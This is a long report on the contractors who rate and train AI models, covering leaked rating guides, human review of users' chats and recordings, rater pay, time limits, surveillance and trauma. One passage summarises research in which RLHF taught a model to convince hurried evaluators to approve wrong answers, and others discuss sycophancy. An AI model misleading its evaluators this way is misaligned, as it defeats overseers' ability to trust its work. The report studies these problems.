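In January 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI and the training-data company Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload real work from past and current jobs. *OpenAI is reportedly asking contractors to upload real work from past jobs* (2026) cites a company presentation and quotes an intellectual property lawyer's warning that OpenAI was "putting itself at great risk". Such files may belong to an employer or contain a customer's confidential information. OpenAI's training-data summary for GPT-5.2 mentions the professionals but not the possibility that their material includes documents produced for other companies. Wired's report doesn't show whether OpenAI used any of these files to train GPT-5.2.

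That September the news site 404 Media obtained guides for a project in which hundreds of contractors rated ChatGPT's answers to real users. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes how contractors read a user's prompt, summarise what the user seems to want, and then rate and critique a set of possible answers. The guides were meant to make ChatGPT less inclined to flatter and agree with users, and to stop it from presenting itself as human. One guide specifies a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

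OpenAI had already published similar aims. TechYes reported that the *Model Spec* targets sycophancy and asks the model to show empathy without faking emotions. Most of the 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists of direct instructions to the model, while the Project Lily guides were for people who scored the model's answers. The reported parts of the guides agree with the *Model Spec*, but raters face a practical difficulty. A warm answer to someone with a bad business plan can easily become flattering, and a rater has to decide where that happens.

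A week later, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported on a document for contractors who check other contractors' work. These reviewers had to catch people who let a chatbot do their work, but they couldn't use AI-detection software, which the document calls unreliable. They also couldn't use AI to translate their comments or correct the grammar. If they suspected someone, they had to judge the overall pattern of the work and keep their reasons to themselves, because contractors who knew the clues could hide them more easily. According to another internal document, OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors.

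Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors Cox interviewed, confirmed that its contracts ban the use of language models to complete projects and that it removes people who break the ban. It did not confirm the details of how reviewers identify offenders. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 doesn't mention any check on whether a person wrote the data that vendors supply.

### A leaked Gemini rule beside the published policy

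The Guardian also saw new guidelines that GlobalLogic sent Gemini's raters in April 2025, including a rule that can be compared closely with a published policy. In the newspaper's paraphrase, repeating hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material, violence, gore or lies was no longer a safety violation as long as the model hadn't generated the content itself. Rachael Sawyer, the rater mentioned earlier, said the model could now repeat a racial slur if the user had used it first. Sawyer dated that change to February and said the model previously couldn't use slurs at all.

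The closest public document is the policy for the Gemini app. Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024) dates the policy's publication to 25 July 2024. Google's early copy and the one online in 2026 have almost the same wording, so the text was very probably in force in April 2025. The table compares the two.

| Type of content | Published policy: Gemini should not produce | Leaked rule, April 2025 | Relation |
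|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech and harassment | Incitement, malicious attacks, or statements that dehumanise protected groups | No violation if the model only repeats it | Mostly adds detail |
| Violence and gore | Sensational, shocking or gratuitous violence | Same | Adds detail, but conflicts if the repeated passage is gratuitous |
| Sexually explicit material | Explicit descriptions of sexual acts, including pornography | Same | Contradicts the wording unless the context justifies an exception |
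| Falsehoods | Inaccuracies that could seriously harm health, safety or finances | Same | Contradicts the policy when the falsehood is dangerous |
| Child safety and dangerous activities | Material that exploits children or enables serious harm | Not among the reported exemptions | No conflict shown |

Suppose a tenant pastes in an abusive message from a neighbour and asks Gemini to summarise it for the landlord. The leaked rule allows the summary to quote a slur from the message. The published policy probably does too, because Gemini is describing an attack rather than making one. However, the policy doesn't mention repetition, which the leaked rule covers.

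The published policy is about the harm an answer could do, whereas the leaked rule is about where the words came from. If a user pastes in a pornographic story to have the spelling corrected and Gemini returns the whole story, the answer doesn't violate the leaked rule, even though it contains the explicit description that the policy prohibits. A false medical claim is worse. If a user writes that people with diabetes can safely stop taking insulin, and Gemini turns the claim into a polished leaflet, the leaflet is as dangerous to readers as it would be if Gemini had made up the claim itself.

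Google qualifies the policy by adding that "context matters" and that it considers educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses. The Guardian also pointed to Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which Google revised on 17 December 2024 to allow exceptions, including where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. The newspaper thought this clause seemed to codify the distinction between generating hate speech and repeating it. The clause doesn't match the leaked rule very well, because the policy restricts what users may do with Google's tools and its exceptions depend on the purpose of the content, while the leaked rule, as reported, has no condition about purpose. Google also wrote in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the revision introduced no new policies and didn't change enforcement.

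Google told the Guardian that its policies on hate speech had not changed. That may be true of the published text, and Sawyer may also be right that raters had to apply a different standard. The leaked rule concerns what raters record as a safety violation, so a rater might still have been able to mark down the insulin leaflet for inaccuracy elsewhere on the form. Judged without the full guidelines, the rule appears to add detail on quoted abuse and to conflict with the policy's wording on pornography and dangerous falsehoods.

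OpenAI publishes its rule for a similar problem. According to TechYes, OpenAI's Model Spec states that the model may transform sensitive content that a user supplies but shouldn't create such content. For example, it should translate a sentence about drugs rather than refuse. Google could have published its own version of the rule without revealing much to competitors.

### Rivals' models and unreleased products

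Nearly every leaked manual includes rulings on borderline cases, since settling those cases is the main reason to write a manual. Rule changes are harder to find, because a reporter needs either two versions of the manual, as Politico had for Apple, or a worker who remembers the old version.

Leaked instructions also show companies using their competitors' models. Business Insider, covering the Scale AI files, reported that ChatGPT was used to improve Bard. That could mean raters compared the two chatbots' answers to find where Bard was weaker, which is ordinary testing. It could also mean Bard was trained to imitate ChatGPT, and OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that Gemini's raters were comparing its answers with those of Anthropic's Claude. Google replied that it compares models to evaluate them but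 doesn't train Gemini on Anthropic's models. Instructions to compare two answers don't show whether a company is testing its model against a competitor's or training it on the competitor's output.

Some project instructions describe products before their release. In July 2025 Business Insider reported on guidelines from the data-labelling company Alignerr for a Meta project called "Omni". Contractors were helping to train chatbots that would message users first and refer to earlier conversations. Meta confirmed that it was testing the feature. Workers can also reveal a product without leaking documents. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, who joined GlobalLogic in autumn 2024, told the Guardian about working on "Google Magi", an AI search product for online shopping.

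## What reviewers show about the handling of user data

Some contractors see users' chats, photos and recordings as well as the rules for judging a model. Companies disclose this human review mainly in privacy notices. Since 2019, reviewers have repeatedly described details the notices left out, including who saw the material and how private some of it was.

### From the user to the reviewer

Normally, people can review a chat or recording only if a consent setting allows the company to use it to improve its products. Many companies switch this setting on by default, or treat use of the feature as agreement. The company then runs a sample of the material through automatic filters, which remove account names, delete telephone numbers or blur faces. Contractors pick up the filtered material as tasks on a web dashboard, read or watch it, and fill in a form.

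The consent setting covers only the person who owns the account. That person can't consent for a friend whose illness they describe to a chatbot, or a stranger who walks past the camera. Changing the setting later may not remove data that reviewers have already seen. Google's privacy information for Gemini, for example, has allowed the company to keep chats that reviewers have seen for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

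Filters are less reliable at detecting details that identify someone without looking like personal data. Software can find a telephone number by its format, but "the only vet in my village" may identify a person just as well. Even a filter that catches 99 per cent of personal details would miss 10,000 out of a million. The dashboard can then partly undo the filtering by showing background about the user, which reviewers may need to judge whether an answer was suitable. Reviewers can report a task as too private, but usually only after they have read it.

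### Voice assistants in 2019

In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that thousands of people, some of them contractors, were listening to recordings from Amazon's Alexa. It had interviewed seven people who had worked on the programme. Two workers in Romania said they reviewed as many as 1,000 clips in a shift, and two had heard what they believed was a sexual assault. Amazon replied that it annotated "an extremely small sample" and that reviewers had no direct access to information that could identify a customer. A screenshot seen by Bloomberg showed the user's first name, an account number and the device's serial number.

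That July a contractor gave the Belgian broadcaster VRT more than 1,000 recordings from Google Assistant. In 153 of them, nobody had deliberately spoken the wake phrase that starts a recording. VRT used addresses mentioned in the clips to find some of the speakers, who recognised their own voices. Removing an account name therefore doesn't make a recording anonymous. Google confirmed that language experts reviewed about 0.2 per cent of audio clips, and accused the contractor of breaking its data security rules. The leak also showed that a reviewer could take users' recordings out of the system, which is a privacy failure even if the disclosure was useful.

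Later that month a contractor who graded recordings from Apple's Siri told the Guardian about hearing medical appointments, drug deals and couples having sex. Apple said that it used less than 1 per cent of daily Siri requests for grading and didn't link them to the user's Apple ID. But the contractor said that data about the user's location, contacts and apps came with the recordings so that graders could check whether Siri had done what the user asked. Thomas le Bonniec, the researcher who later commented on Surge's safety guidance, had done this work for a contracting company in Ireland. In May 2020 he complained to European regulators under his own name that they had done too little about it.

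All three companies admitted the practice and changed their settings within months. Amazon let customers exclude their recordings from human review but left the review on by default. Google paused reviews in the EU, where Hamburg's data protection regulator had opened proceedings, and then asked users to confirm that they wanted it to store their audio. Apple apologised, stopped keeping recordings unless users opted in, and allowed only its own employees to review them. Because this restriction ended the contractors' access, outsiders lost their best source on how Apple's review worked.

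### What Sama's annotators saw through Meta's glasses

Seven years later, people who worked on video gave similar accounts. On 27 February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published an investigation into Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, which have a camera, microphones and an AI assistant. BAKE's *The Oversight Lab has Lodged a Request to The ODPC* also credits the journalist Naipanoi Lepapa, who reported from Kenya. The reporters interviewed current and former employees of both Meta and its vendor Sama, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses*. PiunikaWeb (2026) says they interviewed more than 30 Sama employees, though some may not have worked on the glasses.

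Sama's annotators in Nairobi, who labelled objects in images and videos from Meta's AI glasses, described clips of people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, and others with legible bank cards. In one, the wearer put the glasses on a bedside table, and his wife came into the room and undressed. "I don't think they know, because if they knew, they wouldn't be recording," one worker said of the users. Annotators also read transcripts to check the assistant's answers. The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards* reports that the transcripts included conversations about crimes and protests.

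Meta's software was supposed to blur faces before the footage reached Nairobi, but the annotators said that some faces remained visible. A former Meta employee said the same, explaining that the algorithms sometimes missed faces and bodies in difficult lighting. This is better evidence than the annotators' word alone because the employee worked for the client. Former Meta employees in the United States also said that sensitive data wasn't supposed to be used for training. If they are right, a safeguard failed to exclude much of what the annotators described.

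How the glasses came to record such scenes is less clear. UploadVR points to an update that let the assistant take a picture after any suitable request beginning with "Hey Meta", which made accidental pictures more likely when the glasses misheard. Hamburg's regulator later tested the wake phrase and found few false activations, mostly from similar-sounding words such as "metamorphosis". Even rare errors would produce many pictures across many users, but these would normally be still images, and the annotators described videos. Some of the videos may have come from Live AI, a feature for users in the United States and Canada that allows an ongoing conversation with the assistant and can include video. Others may show people who recorded on purpose without expecting anyone else to watch.

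Meta's terms did mention human review, saying that the company could review users' interactions with its AI and that this review "can be automated or manual". The Decoder found a less obvious problem in the documents. Under the privacy policy, Meta stored voice recordings for product improvement only with the user's active consent, but the assistant automatically processed speech, text, images and sometimes video to work. Users couldn't turn this processing off, and Meta could share the data with third parties.

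Meta acknowledged to reporters that it sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with Meta AI, "as stated in our privacy policy", and said that it filters the data first. According to Digit.fyi, it added that photos and videos stay on the user's device unless the user shares them. But someone who asks the glasses to translate a menu sends Meta a picture of the menu, and of anyone sitting behind it, and may not think of this as sharing.

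Accounts of the consent setting differ too. Gioino (2026), in *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses*, says the footage came from users who opted into data sharing for AI training. But in September Meta told Fortune that "if you use Meta AI, we may review that data", and mentioned no separate choice. The rules may have varied by country and over time. In April 2025, The Verge reported that Meta had emailed owners of the glasses to say they could no longer opt out of having their voice recordings stored, although they could still delete them.

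### Regulators and courts

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), called the report "concerning" and wrote to Meta (Vallance, *Regulator contacts Meta over workers watching intimate AI glasses videos*). Ireland's regulator, which supervises Meta for the EU, also wrote to the company (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2026, *Meta faces UK, EU privacy scrutiny after report on AI glasses*). The public hasn't seen the UK correspondence. The ICO refused a request to release it on 30 March, according to the log entry for *IC-487988-F4L7* (2026).

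The ICO doesn't appear to have announced any outcome on the glasses since then. In November it published a statement about another Meta product, the AI agent Muse, for which Meta agreed to a voluntary scheme of monitoring and reporting. *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) reminds Meta that "users and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. That standard would be demanding if the ICO applied it to the glasses, because the wider public includes people who have never seen Meta's terms.

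The Oversight Lab petitioned Kenya's data protection commissioner on 6 March. The Standard reported that the commissioner's office confirmed on 31 March that it had begun an investigation, including into the use of footage to train Meta's AI, and promised to publish its findings. No findings seem to have appeared by early December, and a new commissioner is about to take over. Ngugi (2026), in *Lydia Chelagat Nominated as Kenya’s Data Commissioner to Succeed Immaculate Kassait*, reported in November that the nominee still had to go before the National Assembly.

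The investigation also matters for transfers of European users' data. The EU has no adequacy decision for Kenya, meaning it hasn't formally found that Kenyan law protects personal data about as well as EU law does, so a company that sends data there needs other legal safeguards, such as standard contract clauses. Msafiri reports in *Kassait wins global privacy award* that the EU and Kenya have moved closer to an agreement. An adequacy decision would make it easier to send footage to Nairobi but wouldn't give Meta a legal basis for using it.

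Hamburg's regulator published a 53-page report on Ray-Ban Meta glasses on 10 September, after taking a pair apart and monitoring the app's network traffic. According to Rijo (2026), in *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent*, it concluded that EU law generally doesn't permit Meta to train AI on bystanders' faces and voices from the glasses. It also found that the warning light on second-generation glasses doesn't come on when the wearer only asks Meta AI about the surroundings. Meta says contractors may review requests to the assistant, so a bystander may get no signal before an image of them enters that process.

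According to *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026), a court in Amsterdam is due to rule by 24 December on whether to halt sales of Meta's smart glasses and bar the company from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. The EU's member states support a change to data protection law that would explicitly recognise AI training as a "legitimate interest", a legal basis that doesn't require consent. If it passes, Meta may find it easier to defend training on such footage, but would still have to tell people about it.

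In the United States, Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu filed a class action against Meta and the glasses' maker, Luxottica of America, on 4 March. They allege that the companies advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" without disclosing that workers in Kenya labelled the footage by hand. *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) reports that an amended complaint of 31 August added people who had never owned the glasses but had been recorded by them. Meta says it will fight the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

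Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. International Business Times UK's *New Meta Glasses Pitch an 'Enhanced Privacy Platform'* (2026) describes a plan Meta announced in September to process the glasses' AI requests privately. If the system works like the one Meta built for WhatsApp, which is designed to keep requests unreadable even to Meta, reviewers could no longer see the requests by default.

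### Project Lily

404 Media obtained the Project Lily guides, which told contractors how to make ChatGPT less flattering. Cox also saw Slack channels, the rating system and several real users' prompts. To protect the sources, Cox quoted none of the prompts. Reviewers choose a task on a dashboard and see the user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation, then summarise the request and rate the answers. This review is separate from the checks that OpenAI had already announced for users who may be planning to hurt someone.

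The dashboard doesn't show usernames, but above some prompts it shows a "user memories summary", which outlines what the person has used ChatGPT for before and sometimes where they live. Reviewers need this summary because they can't judge a personalised answer without knowing what information ChatGPT had about the user. But it also combines details that the user may have given in separate conversations. For example, a reviewer may be able to identify someone who asks about a divorce if the summary shows that they are a dentist in a particular town.

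OpenAI told Cox that a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information, processes the conversations first. In its description of the model, OpenAI warns that it can "miss uncommon identifiers or ambiguous private references" and is less reliable on short passages. The company acknowledged that sensitive details could still get through, and the instructions provide for this by requiring reviewers to escalate tasks that contain personal information. It is unknown how often such details get through, because Cox saw only some of the prompts and OpenAI gave no error rate for this project.

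Other companies besides OpenAI have this problem. In August 2025, contractors who worked on Meta's chatbots told Business Insider that they regularly saw users' names, phone numbers and email addresses. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), it does this for users who switch on the relevant setting, and removes account identifiers first. Outsiders know much less about how Anthropic's review works, because no comparable documents have leaked.

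Two ChatGPT users have since filed a proposed class action, covered in Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy and let outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. Cox's report supports the claim that contractors read real chats, but the figure of millions is so far only an allegation.

### What the notices told users

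The companies' main defence is that users were told about human review and agreed to it. This defence was weak in 2019, when the notices that ordinary customers saw didn't make clear that people might listen. It is stronger for Meta's glasses, because the terms mentioned manual review before the annotators spoke publicly.

| Product | What users could learn from the company beforehand | What reviewers added |
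|---|---|---|
| Alexa, 2019 | Amazon used requests to train its speech systems | People listened, and saw first names and account numbers |
| Google Assistant, 2019 | Google stored recordings and used them to improve its services | Contractors heard conversations recorded by accident |
| Siri, 2019 | Apple used some data to improve Siri | Contractors heard intimate recordings and saw data about the user |
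| Meta glasses, 2026 | Review of AI interactions could be "automated or manual" | Workers in Nairobi saw nudity, bank cards and faces that the software had failed to blur |
| ChatGPT, 2026 | A help page, which OpenAI identified only after 404 Media's report | Contractors saw whole conversations and summaries of users' memories |

ChatGPT is the hardest case to classify. When OpenAI released it in November 2022, a pop-up told new users that AI trainers might review their conversations and asked them not to share sensitive information. In 2026 Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. The company didn't answer before publication and afterwards pointed to a help page. OpenAI therefore hadn't kept human review secret, but someone who joined in 2026 could easily have been unaware of it. Meta was similarly vague with the BBC. It sent a link to its terms but didn't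 identify the sections on human review.

Brian Hall, a privacy lawyer quoted by Gioino, doubted that Meta's policy contains any promise not to use human reviewers. He therefore considered Meta's legal liability uncertain, though he thought the damage to its reputation was much clearer. But the plaintiffs are relying on Meta's advertising as well as its terms. In Williams v. Gerber (2008), the federal appeals court that covers California held that shoppers needn't read an ingredients list to correct a misleading claim on the front of a packet. The same court ruled in McGinity v. Procter & Gamble (2023) that the back label can clarify an ambiguous front label. The phrase "Designed for privacy" is probably vague enough for Meta to argue that its terms clarify it, but "Controlled by you" is harder to reconcile with processing that users can't turn off.

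EU law is stricter about what companies must tell people. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an EU body had passed people's comments to the consultancy Deloitte under codes instead of names. The court held that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, whether or not the recipient could identify them. The case concerned the rules for EU institutions, but these closely follow the general data protection law. As Constantin points out, OpenAI therefore can't excuse a failure to tell users about its reviewers on the grounds that the reviewers don't see usernames. It is still unclear whether a help page is enough to inform users.

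There is less evidence on what users understand, but most of it is unfavourable to the companies. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98 per cent overlooked a clause that demanded their first-born child as payment. In a study published in 2019, Malkin and colleagues surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google smart speakers and found that almost half didn't know the companies kept their recordings. Neither study asked about human reviewers. Some of the prompts Cox saw are more direct evidence, because the users had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation to itself. A few may have wanted only that the chatbot not mention the subject again, but people who expected a contractor to read their words would have had little reason to ask.

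The defence fails almost completely for bystanders. Soares cites a survey by the German organisation HateAid in which 61 per cent of adults didn't recognise the glasses' light as a sign of recording. Even those who did wouldn't have known from the light that an annotator might watch the footage.

A notice shown while people use the product would reach more of them than a paragraph in the terms. Google's Gemini has a line telling users that people review some saved chats. A prompt to choose a setting can also work, depending largely on its design. When Anthropic asked existing Claude users in 2025 whether it could train on their chats, the pop-up had a large "Accept" button and a smaller switch that was already on. Users who clicked "Accept" without changing the switch may have agreed to training without noticing.

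## What workers show about pay, time limits and rating quality

Annotation contractors have said more about their own working conditions than about anything else. Most of this testimony concerns labour rights, but it is also evidence about AI models, because companies use the ratings to train and test them. A rater checking an answer about drug doses may have to guess if they have only three minutes, have had no training, or are afraid of losing the job for being slow.

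### How bad ratings affect a model

The damage from hurried rating depends on the kind of mistake raters make. Suppose that careful raters pick the better of two answers 80 per cent of the time, and that time pressure makes them guess on 30 per cent of tasks. They will then be right 71 per cent of the time. In the standard reward model, the gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from about 1.4 points to 0.9, but the better answer still scores higher. Random errors are also easy to correct. If a company gives each task to three hurried raters whose errors are independent, the majority will be right almost 80 per cent of the time, about as often as one careful rater.

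Errors that raters share are harder to repair. If most hurried raters choose a long, confident answer over a correct one, taking the majority vote won't correct the error, and the reward model learns to score confidence above accuracy. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found a bias of this kind, in which annotators noticed fewer factual errors when a text was assertive.

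In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people between three and ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made the model better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. Their rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24 per cent for the reading questions and 18 per cent for the programming problems. Everyone worked under a time limit, so the experiment can't show how much a longer limit would have helped.

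Researchers have also corrupted preference data on purpose to test its effect on models. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) found that raising the share of wrong preferences by 10 percentage points could lower a model's win rate by 30 points.

There is much less research on how pay, time and training affect the ratings themselves, and it doesn't show that better conditions consistently produce better work. *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (Mason and Watts, 2009) varied the pay for small tasks on Mechanical Turk and found that people who were paid more did more tasks but did them no better. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) tested bonuses for accuracy and found that they worked only where extra effort could improve the result. Extra effort probably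 helps when workers check a chatbot's facts, but it may not help when they judge its tone.

Brief training may not improve ratings much either. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues asked people to tell human writing from text by GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT's models. Untrained evaluators did no better than chance, and the best of three quick training methods raised accuracy to only 55 per cent. Expertise may help more. In *The Perils of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021), Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer found that English teachers could distinguish human stories from a model's, while Mechanical Turk workers could not.

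Most of these experiments used short online tasks and older models. No public study seems to have changed the pay or time limit of commercial chatbot raters and measured the effect on the finished model. AI companies could run that experiment, and perhaps have, but outsiders have to rely mainly on what raters report about their own work.

### Time limits and training

In July 2023 Bloomberg reported on contractors who checked answers from Google's Bard, drawing on interviews with six of them and internal documents. According to the documents, raters could have as little as three minutes to check an answer. The answers covered subjects ranging from medication doses to state laws. In May 2023, Ed Stackhouse, a rater at Appen, had written to Congress that the pace could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. His letter was one worker's prediction and included no measurement of Bard's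 errors, but the documents support his premise that raters had very little time.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity studied American raters from April to July 2025, and the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced the study on 30 September. The 160 respondents worked for 28 vendors, and 69 per cent had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task. More than half of those with a time limit thought it was often too short for accurate work. More than 60 per cent at least occasionally skipped or escalated tasks because of the limit, and 33 per cent did so every week.

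The interviews describe worse outcomes than skipped tasks, which do no harm if someone with more time picks them up. A Telus worker might get five minutes, and five minutes' pay, to check that a YouTube video broke no rules, even if the video lasted three hours. Anyone who kept to the limit would have seen less than 3 per cent of such a video.

A former worker at Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelance AI trainers, had two hours to get a model to give a bad answer and would earn nothing otherwise. That rule could make a safety test overstate how often the model fails, since a worker running out of time has a reason to report a borderline answer as a failure.

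Andrew Lauzon, a senior rater at GlobalLogic, said that raters who didn't know something were told to ask Gemini rather than spend an hour on research. He said this in an interview with the media organisation More Perfect Union, which AWU-CWA and TechEquity quote. If Gemini has a fact wrong, it may well repeat the mistake when a rater checks it. Every rater who follows the instruction would then approve the same false answer, so adding raters wouldn't fix the error.

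The Guardian's September 2025 investigation, which drew on interviews with ten GlobalLogic raters, also described shrinking time limits. One rater, who had to read, fact-check and score answers of about 500 words, had the limit cut from 30 minutes a task to 15. Raters whose scores differed had to meet and agree on one. One rater said the more domineering person sometimes bullied the other into changing an answer. If a company used these final scores to measure how often its raters agreed, the rate would be inflated because the scores were no longer independent.

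AWU-CWA and TechEquity overstate their survey results on training when they report that 87 per cent of respondents "regularly" get tasks they haven't been trained for. That figure includes everyone except the 13 per cent who answered "never", so it counts the 37 per cent who answered "sometimes", meaning at least once a month. Only 46 per cent get such tasks several times a week or more, though that is still high for work that is supposed to correct a model's mistakes.

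A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97 per cent accuracy using guidance that didn't cover many of the answers. A fact-checker in Florida guessed that hasty instructions, which could go through three or four revisions in a row, caused about three-quarters of poor or unusable work. If so, better raters wouldn't remove that cause. At Outlier, someone without business expertise marked down a business specialist's answer, and managers recommended doing more tasks to raise the average rather than appealing.

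Brazilian workers who checked posts for Meta through Appen had a quota that left them 90 seconds for each post. According to Dias, they weren't adequately trained to fact-check the claims they were given, which included claims about politics and the floods that devastated parts of Brazil.

### Pay and unpaid hours

The best-documented case of low pay is Sama's work for OpenAI in Kenya, which has since ended. Time published Billy Perrigo's investigation of it in January 2023, based on payslips, internal documents and interviews with four workers. From late 2021, Sama's employees labelled passages about sexual abuse, murder and suicide so that OpenAI could build a filter for toxic text. They took home between 1.32 and 2 dollars an hour, while OpenAI agreed to pay Sama 12.50 dollars an hour for the work. Sama replied that its rate also covered other costs, and that workers could earn up to 3.74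 dollars an hour after tax.

Perrigo also reported that workers said they had to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, some of them more than 1,000 words long. Sama put the number at 70. A worker would have about two minutes per passage at 250 a shift and nearly eight at 70, so the difference matters for judging how carefully people labelled the data. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support.

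American data workers earn far more, but many still struggle. At the median wage of 15 dollars an hour and 29 paid hours a week, a respondent in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey would make 22,620 dollars a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at the computer for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight, but only 30 per cent were paid for that time. Eight unpaid hours a week would reduce a median worker's effective pay to less than 12 dollars an hour.

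Competition for tasks can make people hurry more than the official limit requires. *Surveillance at Scale*, a report on Outlier published on 15 October 2026 by the research group DiPLab and the technical collective Reversing.Works, draws on 35 interviews with European workers, most of them graduates. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026) describes how Outlier releases tasks in batches that many workers see at once, so whoever clicks first gets the work. Workers usually had about 20 minutes per task, got half the pay if they ran over, and weren't paid for waiting. A former worker under the pseudonym Clara told the magazine of rushing through each task so that others wouldn't take the next one.

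Outlier's recruitment campaigns promised up to 30 or 40 dollars an hour. The people in the report earned an average of about 1,200 euros a month, roughly 30 per cent below their cost of living. Converting the monthly figure into an hourly wage would require knowing how many hours they worked, and some may have wanted only a few.

SOMO cites a 2025 Equal Times investigation in which Filipinos who labelled data for Google's self-driving cars through Scale AI reported earning less than the legal minimum wage, with no health insurance or paid leave. According to the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, Alexis Chávez found that Mechanical Turk paid workers in Venezuela in gift cards, which they had to exchange for usable money through intermediaries.

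### Tracking at Outlier

*Surveillance at Scale* also identified 16 tools that Outlier used to monitor its workers. Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, cites a Reuters report of up to 19 tools and of activity records that could be used to replay a work session. On 27 October the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* puts the platform's workforce at more than 900,000 freelancers, but the complaints concern five individuals, and the larger figure doesn't show how many people the tools tracked.

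The complaints allege that trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran while people worked, and that Outlier repeatedly scanned workers' faces. They also allege that Scale didn't answer workers' subject access requests. If so, workers couldn't use the law to get the records that would settle disputes about their hours and pay. No regulator has ruled on the complaints. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Scale called the claims unfounded and inaccurate, and said that contributors are told about its practices and must consent to them.

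Scale's own documents confirm some of the monitoring. On certain projects, a tool captures an image of the worker's screen about once a minute. Popular AI found that the notice for this tool, dated August 2026, relies on Scale's "legitimate interests" rather than on consent. According to the notice, an automatic detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single image. Scale says the monitoring prevents fraud, protects clients' secrets and ensures accurate pay, and that workers switch the tool on themselves. Workers can refuse, but then they can't do paid work on those projects.

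Workers outside Outlier fear suspension too. In the American survey, 31 per cent of respondents had been suspended, and most of them weren't paid while suspended. Only 14 per cent found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. A rater who doesn't know what will trigger a suspension has a reason to choose whichever score looks normal, even if an unusual one would be more accurate. This effect is plausible, but neither the survey nor the Outlier interviews measured it.

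### Psychological harm

Content moderators and some raters have to look at violence and abuse for hours at a time. *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), by the human rights organisation Equidem, is one of the larger interview studies of the effects. Equidem spoke to 113 workers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines, and its summary also mentions Ghana. The interviews took place between August and October 2024, according to Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*. Forty-two of the workers were at outsourcing firms serving Meta, 24 at firms serving TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and 17 at firms serving OpenAI.

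Interviewees described insomnia, depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and suicidal thoughts. One had lost 15 kilos in six to eight months. Some supervisors threatened workers who took more than an hour and a half of well-being breaks a week.

In the study, workers in Colombia and Kenya reported having 7 to 12 seconds for each case and reviewing 700 to 1,000 cases a shift. But 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each take only three hours and 20 minutes. The shortest times may apply to certain kinds of post, or leave out loading and breaks. Even over a full eight-hour shift, a moderator reviewing 1,000 cases would have an average of less than half a minute for each.

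Bonuses added to the pressure on workers, because they could make up 70 per cent of a worker's pay and managers withheld them when people missed targets. Altiorem says Equidem recommends that companies cap them at 25 per cent.

In the Data Workers' Inquiry, the workers themselves are the researchers. They choose their own questions, interview colleagues and publish the results as reports, films or comics. Nineteen workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany carried out the inquiries on its main list, and the project now covers nine countries. Workers may tell a colleague things they wouldn't tell a visiting academic. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, who moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi, wrote about moderators who took drugs to cope with the work, though the method is less suited to counting how many did so.

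The inquiries also cover less obvious strains. Clara and B's comic *Behind the Face of AI* (2026) is about working through Outlier as "human chatbots" for a large social media company. Yasser Yousef Alrayes, a student and annotator in Syria, made a film about the difficulties that inadequate training caused.

Some of the medical evidence is stronger than interview testimony. By December 2024 a psychiatrist in Nairobi had diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 former Facebook moderators. The diagnoses rest on clinical examinations, but they formed part of the moderators' lawsuit against Meta and Sama, so a court may want an independent assessment. Altiorem mentions a Spanish court that recognised a moderator's trauma as a work-related injury.

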